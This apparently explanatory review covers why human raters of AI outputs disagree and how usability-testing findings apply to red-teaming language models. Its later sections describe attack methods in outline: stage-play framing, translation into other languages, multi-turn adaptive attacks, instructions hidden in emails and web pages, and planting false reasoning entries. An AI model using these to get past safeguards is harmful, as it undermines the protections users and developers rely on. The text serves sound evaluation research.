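Suppose rater A gives two replies harm scores of 70 and 50, and rater B gives them 50 and 30. They agree about which reply is worse and differ only in leniency. This difference is called level noise. Rater C gives the replies 30 and 50, so C is as lenient as B on average but disagrees with both A and B about which reply is worse. This kind of disagreement is called pattern noise.

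Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) measured both in *Two Emojis of Difference*. Eight language models summarised 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent speakers then rated every summary from 1 to 5 for how well it captured the sentence's emotion.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Raters' general leniency | 29.1% |
| Raters' responses to particular sentences | 22.9% |
| Sentences | 7.3% |
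| Other interactions | about 8% |
| Residual | 32.6% |

One rater's scores averaged 4.35 and another's 2.86. Leniency does not affect which model wins, because a lenient rater raises every model's score. But the raters also had different tastes. Each additional emoji added about 0.33 points to one rater's scores and 0.09 to another's, and made no clear difference to the third's. Leaving out one rater at a time changed the winning model in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku's rank ranged from first to last.

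The exact shares are unreliable because there were only three raters. A 95% confidence interval for the variance in leniency would run from about a quarter of the estimate to about forty times it. No rater scored the same summary twice, so the residual combines chance with any lasting reactions individual raters had to particular summaries.

Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that ranking the models with a reliability of 0.80 would take 27 raters, and that three raters could not reach that level no matter how many sentences they rated.

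Raters agree more closely in some studies. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters when nine people rated 300 language-model responses. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found much less agreement among three experts who rated responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in a single expert's ratings reflected differences between the responses, and the figure was 16% for ratings of the likelihood of harm. Experts can disagree widely, at least on a subject where they follow different schools of thought.

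### Rating the same thing twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of AI responses, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before 68% of the time. They were least consistent when they had originally thought one response only slightly better.

If someone has a preference but follows it only 80% of the time, their two answers to the same comparison will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two people with identical preferences who waver equally would also agree only 68% of the time. This calculation ignores answers of "about the same". Also, with only 75 comparisons, the true consistency could be from about 57% to 78%. But the calculation suggests that much of the disagreement between raters could arise even if their tastes were the same.

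People can be inconsistent within minutes. Kirk and colleagues had participants talk to four models, then rank them and rate each one from 0 to 100. The highest-rated model was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials. Some mismatches may be near-ties, and some may come from the different question formats.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated the subjectivity of 250 texts a second time. Their second ratings correlated with each other at 0.68, more strongly than either annotator's second ratings correlated with their own first ratings. The annotators may have come to understand the task in the same way. But they had originally been more than 50 points apart on some of the 250 texts, and gaps that large tend to shrink on a second attempt by chance alone.

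A person can rate single items inconsistently and still show a recognisable pattern across many. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), each participant judged 30 emotional scenarios on 17 scales. The researchers measured how each person's ratings differed from those of others who rated the same scenarios, then compared these differences between two halves of the person's ratings. The differences correlated at 0.66, compared with about zero when the researchers shuffled the raters' identities. If both halves came from one sitting, though, the person's mood that day could explain part of the pattern.

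Two other analyses also found that raters have lasting habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines four people's judgments of how pairs of sentences were logically related. One chose "neutral" most often and another chose "contradiction" most often. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) concludes from a case study that disagreement came mainly from individual annotators' stable tendencies and from pairs who consistently agreed or differed, and less from ambiguous items.

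### How much demographics and attitudes explain

Homan and colleagues analysed how 252 raters in India and the United States judged the DICES conversations. A model based only on the identity of the rater and the conversation accounted for 58.8% of the variation in judgments. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%.

Demographics may still be important despite the small increase. The simpler model already included each rater's leniency, whatever its cause, so demographics could explain much of that leniency without improving the total. The demographic variables and phase together accounted for 28% by themselves. Phase had some of the largest effects, partly because the third phase contained more harmful conversations, so demographics alone must account for less than 28%.

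Some conversations sharply divided groups of raters. In one, the human suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Sixteen of 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with nine of 25 White raters. But the researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and race by itself made no clear difference to the ratings across the dataset.

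Homan and colleagues found larger differences for combinations of characteristics. East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, but the dataset had only 24 East Asian raters of either gender. Indigenous raters reacted more strongly than White raters to the most harmful conversations, but there were only ten Indigenous raters. The researchers also conclude that younger raters reported more unsafe conversations, although one passage of the paper describes the opposite.

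Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, use a ratio to test whether a group has its own view:

group association = agreement within the group / agreement with people outside it

A value above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders. To check whether such a value could arise by chance, the researchers shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times and counted how often a random group scored as high. They found groups with significantly different views in DICES and in ratings of offensive social media posts.

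The choice of statistical model can determine whether a group difference looks real. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset that includes ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are. Black participants gave higher ratings than other groups, and people over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people. The analysis controlled for differences between comments but not between individual raters. Each person had rated about 50 comments, so a few people who gave unusually high ratings could account for a group's higher ratings.

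Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed POPQUORN and three similar datasets with a separate term for each rater's leniency. To see which effects recurred, they split the raters of one dataset in half and drew three samples from another dataset.

| Dataset | Raters | Characteristics with a clear effect by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | 262 | none |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 1,385 | none |
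| D3CODE | 4,309 | concern for protecting vulnerable people, in both halves |
| CTDP | 10,958 in the full dataset | being fine with seeing the comment, or wanting it removed, in all three samples |

The two CTDP attitudes measure almost the same thing as the toxicity ratings, because someone who wants a comment removed will tend to call it toxic. Concern for vulnerable people is more informative because it is a general moral attitude that the researchers measured separately from the comments.

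Raters' characteristics more often mattered in combination with the content being rated. In POPQUORN, for instance, hateful words influenced older raters' scores more than younger raters'. Only about half of the effects in D3CODE appeared in both halves of the raters, even though the halves had similar backgrounds and rated the same comments. Maurer and colleagues' method also shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so "none" in the table does not rule out modest group differences.

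In PluriHarms, raters' demographic and psychological characteristics explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, while features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%. People who had seen more toxic content online gave higher ratings, and male, liberal or more educated raters gave lower ones. Li and colleagues consider the 2.3% a small but systematic signal.

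It could also be chance. Their model, like the original POPQUORN analysis, had no leniency term for individual raters. If lasting differences in leniency made up 20% of all variation, 13 random characteristics of 100 people would explain, on average, 13/99 of that 20%, or 2.6% of the total. Including combinations of characteristics raised the explained share to 6.9%, but the researchers selected those predictors from a much larger set, which makes chance associations more likely.

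### Measured personality

Few of these studies measured the Big Five. One that did is *P1SCO* (2026), in which people labelled texts for social dimensions such as knowledge and support. People who scored higher on openness used the "knowledge" label somewhat more often, and those who scored higher on conscientiousness used "support" more often. All the correlations were small, and *P1SCO* describes the results as exploratory. They don't measure whether people recognised harmful content.

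Li and colleagues asked their raters four questions about intellect and imagination, which are part of openness. But before relating the answers to harm ratings, they combined them with measures of empathy, moral concern about harm and fairness, and familiarity with AI. Their results therefore cannot show how openness alone relates to harm ratings. Large surveys have linked openness to higher usability ratings, but neither they nor Li and colleagues' study measured how a single Big Five trait relates to judgments of harmful AI output.

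### Ratings constructed on the spot

Developers use people's ratings to train language models, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should find out whether the ratings express real preferences before deciding how to combine them. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and that some give nearly random answers when asked the same question again months later.

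Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes. A constructed preference has slightly more basis, because the rater forms a judgment on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Different wording may prompt different considerations and so produce a different score.

To look for this, they found three pairs of PluriHarms requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 71% of 281 comparisons, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other, but in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

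The two reactor requests may not have seemed equivalent to the rater. The one about maximising power sounds more like ordinary engineering, and someone who knows little about reactors could sincerely think it harmless. The rating would then reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a preference. Three pairs are also too few to show how often wording has such effects on other subjects.

PRISM looked for cases where one person had rated an identical reply to the same prompt more than once. One participant rated a chatbot's routine answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

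Ghafouri and colleagues selected 44 such cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions therefore apply only to inconsistent ratings. PRISM also showed people up to four replies side by side at the start of a conversation, so a rater whose taste never changed could reasonably give the same greeting 100 next to three worse replies and 10 next to three better ones.

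It is unclear how common inconsistency is in PRISM. The paper reports that 20% of near-identical pairs differed by 15 points or more, and that the average difference across all pairs was 23.7. Both can be true only if that 20% differed by nearly 60 points on average, whereas the 44 exact repeats differed by an average of 35.

Inconsistency may also bias the overall result. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, and excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency makes ratings more permissive. But a strict rater who scores almost everything 90 or above has little room to be inconsistent, so excluding inconsistent raters may partly mean excluding lenient ones.

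Demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency. Carelessness is another possible cause, but inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks. The researchers accept that some ratings express stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better.

### Disagreement as information

Other researchers think much of the disagreement is worth keeping. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" instead of "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that the views can't all be right. It assumes that people usually give their best judgment, and that several labels may be reasonable when a text is ambiguous or the question has more than one correct answer.

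Good evidence for this view comes from rating patterns that neither general leniency nor random answering can explain. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) measured raters' beliefs, such as how much they value free speech and how harmful they think hate speech is. According to Maurer and colleagues' summary, more conservative raters found anti-Black statements less toxic than other raters did, but found posts in African American English more toxic.

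Experience may also help people notice harm. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) asked one of two groups, of 60 and 44 people, to recall relevant experiences from their own lives. That group's harm ratings averaged 3.12 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.78 for the other group. The paper treats two explanations as possible. The group may have recognised harms that they would otherwise have missed, or guessed that the researchers wanted them to find harm.

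The mental-health experts also disagreed systematically. On some questions, one expert tended to score high where the others scored low, which the researchers attribute to different clinical frameworks. An organiser can look up raters' training, though not their temperament, before choosing them.

Systematic disagreement can also come from labeling mistakes rather than from differences in values or expertise. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 cases in which most human annotators disagreed with most of three language models. Some annotators had chosen only one category when several applied, for example filing a conversation under financial harm but not under non-violent crime. Averaging more ratings would not correct a mistake that many annotators share.

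DICES illustrates how hard it is to separate mistakes from sincere views. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 raters as unreliable. One warning sign was disagreeing unusually often with other raters, which could reflect either carelessness or a rare but sincere opinion. *DICES Dataset* (2023) acknowledges that telling the two apart needs more work.

Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back after about two years and showed 530 of them what they had written about how an AI should behave. Of these, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. However, agreeing with an earlier statement is easier than producing it again, and nearly half chose to edit theirs, though usually only a little. People can also hold a stable opinion about AI in general while their ratings of particular replies change.

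The same participants tried one model adapted to their own earlier ratings and another trained on everyone's ratings. They rated the individual version only about 1.5 points higher out of 100. They may have had largely the same tastes, or about 46 earlier ratings per person, on average, may have been too few to learn individual tastes.

Personalisation helped more clearly in PluriHarms, where models predicted harm ratings better when Li and colleagues adapted them to individual raters. This suggests that each person's ratings are somewhat consistent, since their other ratings would otherwise be no help. But the models could have improved just by learning how strict each rater is, without learning what that person finds harmful.

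### Recognising a flaw and finding it

Everyone in PluriHarms saw the requests about reactors, whereas a red-teamer would first have to think of asking about reactors and then find wording that the model answered. For a red-teamer,

chance of reporting a flaw = chance of bringing it out × chance of recognising it once it appears

Suppose tester A brings out 10 of a model's flaws and recognises 90% of them, while tester B brings out 30 and recognises 50%. A rating study would identify A as the better judge, but B would be the more productive red-teamer, reporting 15 flaws to A's nine.

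The two abilities don't always go together. In STAR, group members judged hate speech more strictly but were not measurably better at eliciting it. Stable differences between raters therefore can't establish that red-teamers differ in the same way. To find out, a researcher would have to give the same people both tasks and have others judge the results of their attacks, so that leniency towards their own attacks did not count as skill.

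## How far the usability findings carry over to red-teaming

Red-teamers have to get a model to show a flaw before they can report it, unlike output raters and many usability evaluators. This and several other differences affect how much red-teamers are likely to disagree and how much of that disagreement personality could cause. No one seems to have compared red-teaming and usability evaluation directly, so most of what follows is inference.

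### From evaluating an interface to attacking a model

Two people who watch the same recordings share about 40% of their findings, compared with a median of 17% when evaluators watch different users or inspect an interface freely. Red-teaming is closer to free inspection, because testers choose what to try, so their lists should agree less than the lists of people who watch the same recordings. Free choice also gives testers' personality traits more opportunity to affect what they find, but the same is true of their knowledge and habits. A curious person and an orderly one see the same screens in a recording, but with a chatbot they might spend the hour on different subjects.

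A language model also has far more places to look for flaws than an interface does. Suppose every tester notices 60% of the flaws in whatever they examine. If two testers each examine the whole of a small interface, both will find about 43% of the flaws that either finds. If each instead examines a random tenth of the subjects a model can discuss, that overlap falls to about 3%, even though the testers are just as perceptive. Real overlap should be higher than 3%, because many testers start with the same obvious subjects and narrow instructions make their choices more alike.

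An interface usually responds the same way to the same action, but a model may respond differently to the same prompt. If a prompt exposes a flaw half the time and two red-teamers each send it once, there is a 25% chance that both will see the flaw and a 50% chance that only one will. This randomness adds disagreement between red-teamers. It also makes each person's score less reliable, so any link between scores and a personality trait is harder to detect. Persistence may be an exception, because someone who sends the prompt five times has a 97% chance of seeing the flaw at least once.

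Usability evaluators compile lists of problems, but developers of AI models often want to know whether anyone can achieve a single serious success. Anthropic's bug bounty for Claude Fable 5 looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. According to SecurityWeek, more than 1,000 hours of testing produced none. If two equally good teams each have a 5% chance of success, they will get the same result about 90% of the time, nearly always because both fail. If each has a 50% chance, they will get different results half the time. Looking for a single success can therefore lower or raise disagreement, depending on how hard the model is to break. If everyone fails, the results provide no evidence about the role of traits.

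When success is rare, the best tester matters more than the average one, so a weak link between a trait and ability becomes slightly more useful. If the trait and ability both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.2, about 70% of the top 1% of testers by ability are in the upper half on the trait. Five people recruited from that half would have about a 7% chance of including one of these testers, compared with 5% for five recruited at random.

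People also learn as they go. Seven German-speaking participants in Law and Hvannberg's test did two very similar tasks, describing first some teaching material and then a teaching activity. Only two problems from the first task came up again in the second, apparently because the participants had learned to work around the others. They also met 22 new problems, five of them severe, not counting those specific to the second task, but two of the seven participants accounted for 18 of these.

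Red-teamers get clearer feedback than test users because a reply often shows immediately whether an attack worked. They tend to reuse what worked first, so early luck could produce lasting differences in style that an observer might mistake for personality. But if testers share their tricks, their findings should become more alike.

Feffer and colleagues found that organisers of red-teaming motivate participants with anything from fixed pay and prize money to an appeal to help make AI safe. A prize for the most successes should lower disagreement between red-teamers because it encourages everyone to attack the easiest targets, while a bounty for the first person to report a flaw should raise it by rewarding people for looking where others haven't. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues paid each of their usability professionals $30 regardless of how many flaws they found. Large rewards may make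 conscientiousness matter less during the exercise, because they give careless people a reason to be careful, but rewards also affect who takes part.

Most of these differences suggest that red-teamers with open-ended instructions will disagree more than usability evaluators do. Their agreement is probably below 40%. Traits could have a larger effect on what red-teamers find, but the extra randomness makes that effect harder to detect.

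### When two attacks reveal the same flaw

It is hard to tell whether two usability evaluators have reported the same problem, even when both describe the same button. In red-teaming, the answer also depends on what counts as a flaw. OpenAI distinguishes an issue, such as hate speech, from an example of that issue and from the attacks that produce the example.

Suppose one red-teamer gets a model to explain how to steal a car and another gets it to explain how to build a bomb, both by setting the request in a stage play. They have found different examples of the same issue (illicit advice) by the same method. If the second red-teamer had asked for the bomb instructions in Danish instead, the methods would differ too. In both cases, an organiser would report perfect agreement when matching findings by issue and none when matching them by example.

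Broad categories can also hide what is new about a finding. If the category is "illicit advice", the tenth way to obtain it looks like a duplicate even if it gets past a safeguard that stopped the other nine. Removing near-identical prompts has the opposite problem, because it leaves duplicates that are worded differently.

The choice of method should depend on the purpose of the exercise. A developer who wants to repair a model could treat two attacks as the same flaw if one repair stops both, much as usability researchers can match problems that have similar solutions. But a repair may be so broad that it stops unrelated attacks too, and training a model against one attack often changes its other behaviour.

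Organisers can design the report form to make matching easier. Feffer and colleagues found that formats ranged from free-form reports to mandatory templates. If a form had separate fields for the issue, the example and the method, a researcher could calculate any-two agreement for each. A personality study would need all three figures, since an inventive person might find new methods without finding any new issues. Saving the full conversation would also let someone replay the attack several times to check that the flaw is real.

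### How quickly a team's findings add up

Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, popularised a formula for how much a group will find:

share of flaws found = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one person has a chance p of finding a given flaw, that person has a chance 1 − p of missing it, and the chance that n people all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Nielsen's average for p across many projects was 31%. At that rate, five people would find 84% of the flaws (Nielsen gives 85%), and each additional person would add less than the one before.

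The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose p is 0.61 for half of them and 0.01 for the other half. The average is still 0.31, but five people will find 99% of the easy flaws and only 5% of the hard ones, or 52% overall. Ten people will find about 55%, whereas the formula predicts 98%. Rare jailbreaks are likely to be in the hard half, so applying the "five users" rule to red-teaming would be a mistake.

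The formula also assumes that people search independently. If they have all read the same list of jailbreaks, the second person will mostly repeat what the first one found. *Why and when five test users aren't enough* adds that the formula makes unwarranted assumptions about how people differ in discovering problems.

Without a complete list of flaws, estimates of p also tend to be too high. Law and Hvannberg concluded from their average user's detection rate of 14% that 11 users would find 80% of the problems. But their 17 users ran into problems 207 times, and 41 problems were seen by only one user. By a standard rule of thumb, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new problem is about 41/207, or 20%. The average user ran into 12 problems, so an eighteenth user would probably have added two or three new ones.

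The formula sometimes works well despite all this. In Zhong and colleagues' study, professionals each found about 18% of the real flaws in one app and 17% in the other. From those rates, the formula predicts that five of them together would find 63% of the flaws in the first app and 61% in the second. They actually found 57% and 63%.

Nielsen recommended testing with five users, fixing the problems they find, and testing again, because repairs can fail or cause new problems. AI developers do something similar when they train a model on successful attacks and then attack it again. The remaining flaws are harder to find, so p should fall from one round to the next.

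### Choosing by personality or adding another person

A company that wants to improve a red team could select people with a promising trait, give applicants a trial task, or hire one more person. The following comparison of these options is an illustration and doesn't come from a study. It assumes that the average person finds 30% of the flaws, that ability varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the trait correlates at 0.2 with ability. It also uses the simple formula, which assumes that all flaws are equally visible and that people search independently.

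People in the top half on the trait score about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so their ability averages 0.2 × 0.8 × 10, or 1.6, points higher.

| Team | Average share found by each person | Share found by the team |
|---|---|---|
| Five people, unselected | 30% | 83% |
| Five from the top half on the trait | 31.6% | 85% |
| Five from the top tenth on the trait | 33.5% | 87% |
| Six people, unselected | 30% | 88% |
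| Five from the top half on a trial task | 36% | 89% |

Selecting people from the top half on the trait adds two points, while hiring a sixth person adds five. To be as useful as a sixth person, the trait would have to correlate with ability at about 0.6, much higher than the better studies of personality and finding flaws suggest.

Selecting people with a trial task does best in this example, but the example assumes a reliability of 0.57, the figure for Nielsen and Molich's students on two similar telephone services. Results from the red-teaming contest with eleven challenges suggest a reliability of about 0.34 for a single challenge. At that reliability, the team selected by trial would find 88%, the same as six unselected people. A trial would also be less useful if the real work covered different subjects from the trial.

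Questionnaires cost little, so a company with many applicants might still use one if it knew that a trait helped people find flaws. But it should not rely on applicants' ratings of their own expertise. Among Law and Hvannberg's test users, self-rated experience was almost unrelated to the number of problems found per minute (the correlations were about 0.07).

### The case for mixed teams

A red team finds more flaws when its members miss different ones. Suppose half of a model's flaws concern medicine and half concern malware. A specialist finds 50% of the flaws in their own subject and 10% in the other, so each specialist finds 30% of all the flaws on average. Four medical specialists will together find 64%. Adding two more medical specialists raises that to 73%, while replacing two of the original four with malware specialists raises it to 80%.

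*Usability Evaluation for Online Professional Search in the Dutch Archaeology Domain* (Brandsen, Verberne and colleagues, 2021) offers some evidence for mixing evaluators from different backgrounds. Ten archaeologists from universities, companies and government tried out a search engine for excavation reports. They mentioned 31 different problems, 18 of which were mentioned by only one of the three groups. New problems became rare after the fifth person, but the ninth, the only one who did commercial excavations, added two more.

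This is weaker evidence than it seems. A problem that only one person mentions can come from only one group. Six of the ten people were academics, so two people chosen at random would belong to the same group 38% of the time. One excavator is also too few to show that excavators in general notice different things.

Nielsen recommends testing three or four users from each group when a website has two very different kinds of user, because the formula holds only for comparable people. A red-team organiser could similarly recruit several testers from each language group or profession.

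Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, makes a related argument with an example from cryptography. Academic cryptographers were good at checking the mathematics of security systems, but a 1993 survey of cash machine fraud traced almost all of it to faulty implementation and human procedures. More mathematicians would not have helped much, because people who knew about hardware and organisations were better placed to spot these problems.

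A mix of personalities would also help a team if curious and orderly people found different flaws, but there is very little evidence that they do. An organiser has better reasons to look for people with different knowledge.

### Automated evaluators

Language models can now do much of the searching for flaws. Zhong and colleagues pooled the findings of GPT-4, their freelance professionals and five research assistants, and three researchers decided which were real flaws. The table gives the combined results for both apps.

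| | GPT-4 | Five professionals per app |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws, out of 246 | 184 | 147 |
| Most severe flaws, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |
| Flaws involving several screens, out of 13 | 6 | 11 |
| False alarms | 95 | 9 |

GPT-4 found more real flaws than five professionals together, especially small faults of layout. But about a third of what it reported was wrong. For example, it criticised the Wi-Fi symbol in the phone's status bar, which was not part of the app. It also reported the same flaw on screen after screen. One professional noticed that an app used "courses", "collections", "lessons" and "sessions" inconsistently, which GPT-4 missed. These results are for 2024 models, and newer ones may well make fewer such mistakes.

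Automated attackers have since outperformed human red-teamers on some tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again, much as a person would, and that OpenAI intends it to supplement human red-teaming. OpenAI tested it in a copy of the contest in which people hid instructions in emails and web pages. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

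Developers still combine human and automated red-teaming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with requests from human red-teamers, prompts written by attacker models, and automated attackers that change their approach over several turns. It also includes 1,810 attacks selected from contests run by the security company Gray Swan. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Reusing contest attacks gives developers a fixed test that they can repeat on every new model, but it will not reveal kinds of attack that nobody used in the contests.

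Anthropic likewise reports results from external red-teaming, adaptive automated attackers and a live bug bounty together. SC Media describes automated attacks on Claude Fable 5 that ran for up to 400 turns and let the attacker go back and try again whenever the model blocked it. These attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Contests are also still used, and NIST, the US standards institute, considers them a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack.

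### Whether models find different flaws or repeat one another's

Running the same model a second time adds little, unlike adding a second evaluator. GPT-4 found 73% of the real flaws in one app. Repeat runs recovered about 94% of the first list and found roughly the same share of real flaws. If the runs had been independent, two together would have found 93% of the real flaws.

Using different models may not help much either. Zhong and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and neither found a real flaw that was missing from the combined list from people and GPT-4. That list included 62 real flaws that people had found and GPT-4 had missed. But the list was already long when the other models started, and people decided which flaws were real. The researchers do not report how many of those 62 flaws Gemini and Claude found.

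The models seem to have made many of the same mistakes. Gemini reported 137 of the 147 false alarms on the final list, so it must also have reported at least 85 of GPT-4's 95. Some of the paper's other counts do not fit these figures, so the exact overlap is uncertain.

An attacker that performs consistently can also miss the same route every time. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) analyses 400 attempts by language models to break into the same vulnerable computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite broke in fully 85% of the time, but it never tried login details from one service on another. More runs would have confirmed the same weaknesses without testing that route.

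Developers have tried to make automated attackers more varied. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that these attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* proposes rewarding the attacker for differing from its own past attempts, which made attacks considerably more varied and only slightly less effective. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also used attackers that were not used to train the model. Resistance to them is better evidence of general robustness than resistance to a familiar attacker, especially since OpenAI describes some of them as quite different from those used in training.

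Automated attackers can find new methods too. According to gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, GPT-Red discovered an attack that plants a false entry in the target's record of its own reasoning. The article adds that OpenAI still needed people for attacks that use images or several turns. By September, though, OpenAI was also running automated attacks over several turns.

GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%, but these figures don't show whether GPT-Red found everything the humans did. It may have succeeded in every scenario where a person did, or, since the figures total less than 100%, the two may have succeeded in entirely different scenarios. The scenarios were also chosen beforehand, so the comparison measured how well each could reach a given goal rather than whether either would think of a new one.

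Gaikwad argues that automation is better at searching a fixed list of harms but cannot find harms that the list leaves out. To illustrate this, Gaikwad gave a small open-weight model 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A second model classified none of the English answers as unsafe, but it classified 35 of the 375 answers in the other languages as unsafe. No Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers, so some of the 35 may be misclassified.

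The experiment supports testing in more languages, but it is weak evidence that only people can find such gaps. People only chose the languages, while software translated the requests and judged the answers. A language model could suggest languages too, and OpenAI's 2024 method already used one to propose goals for the attacker. To find out what people still add, a developer could give people and models the same open-ended task and the same time. The developer could then match their findings by issue as well as by method, and count the real flaws that only the people found.
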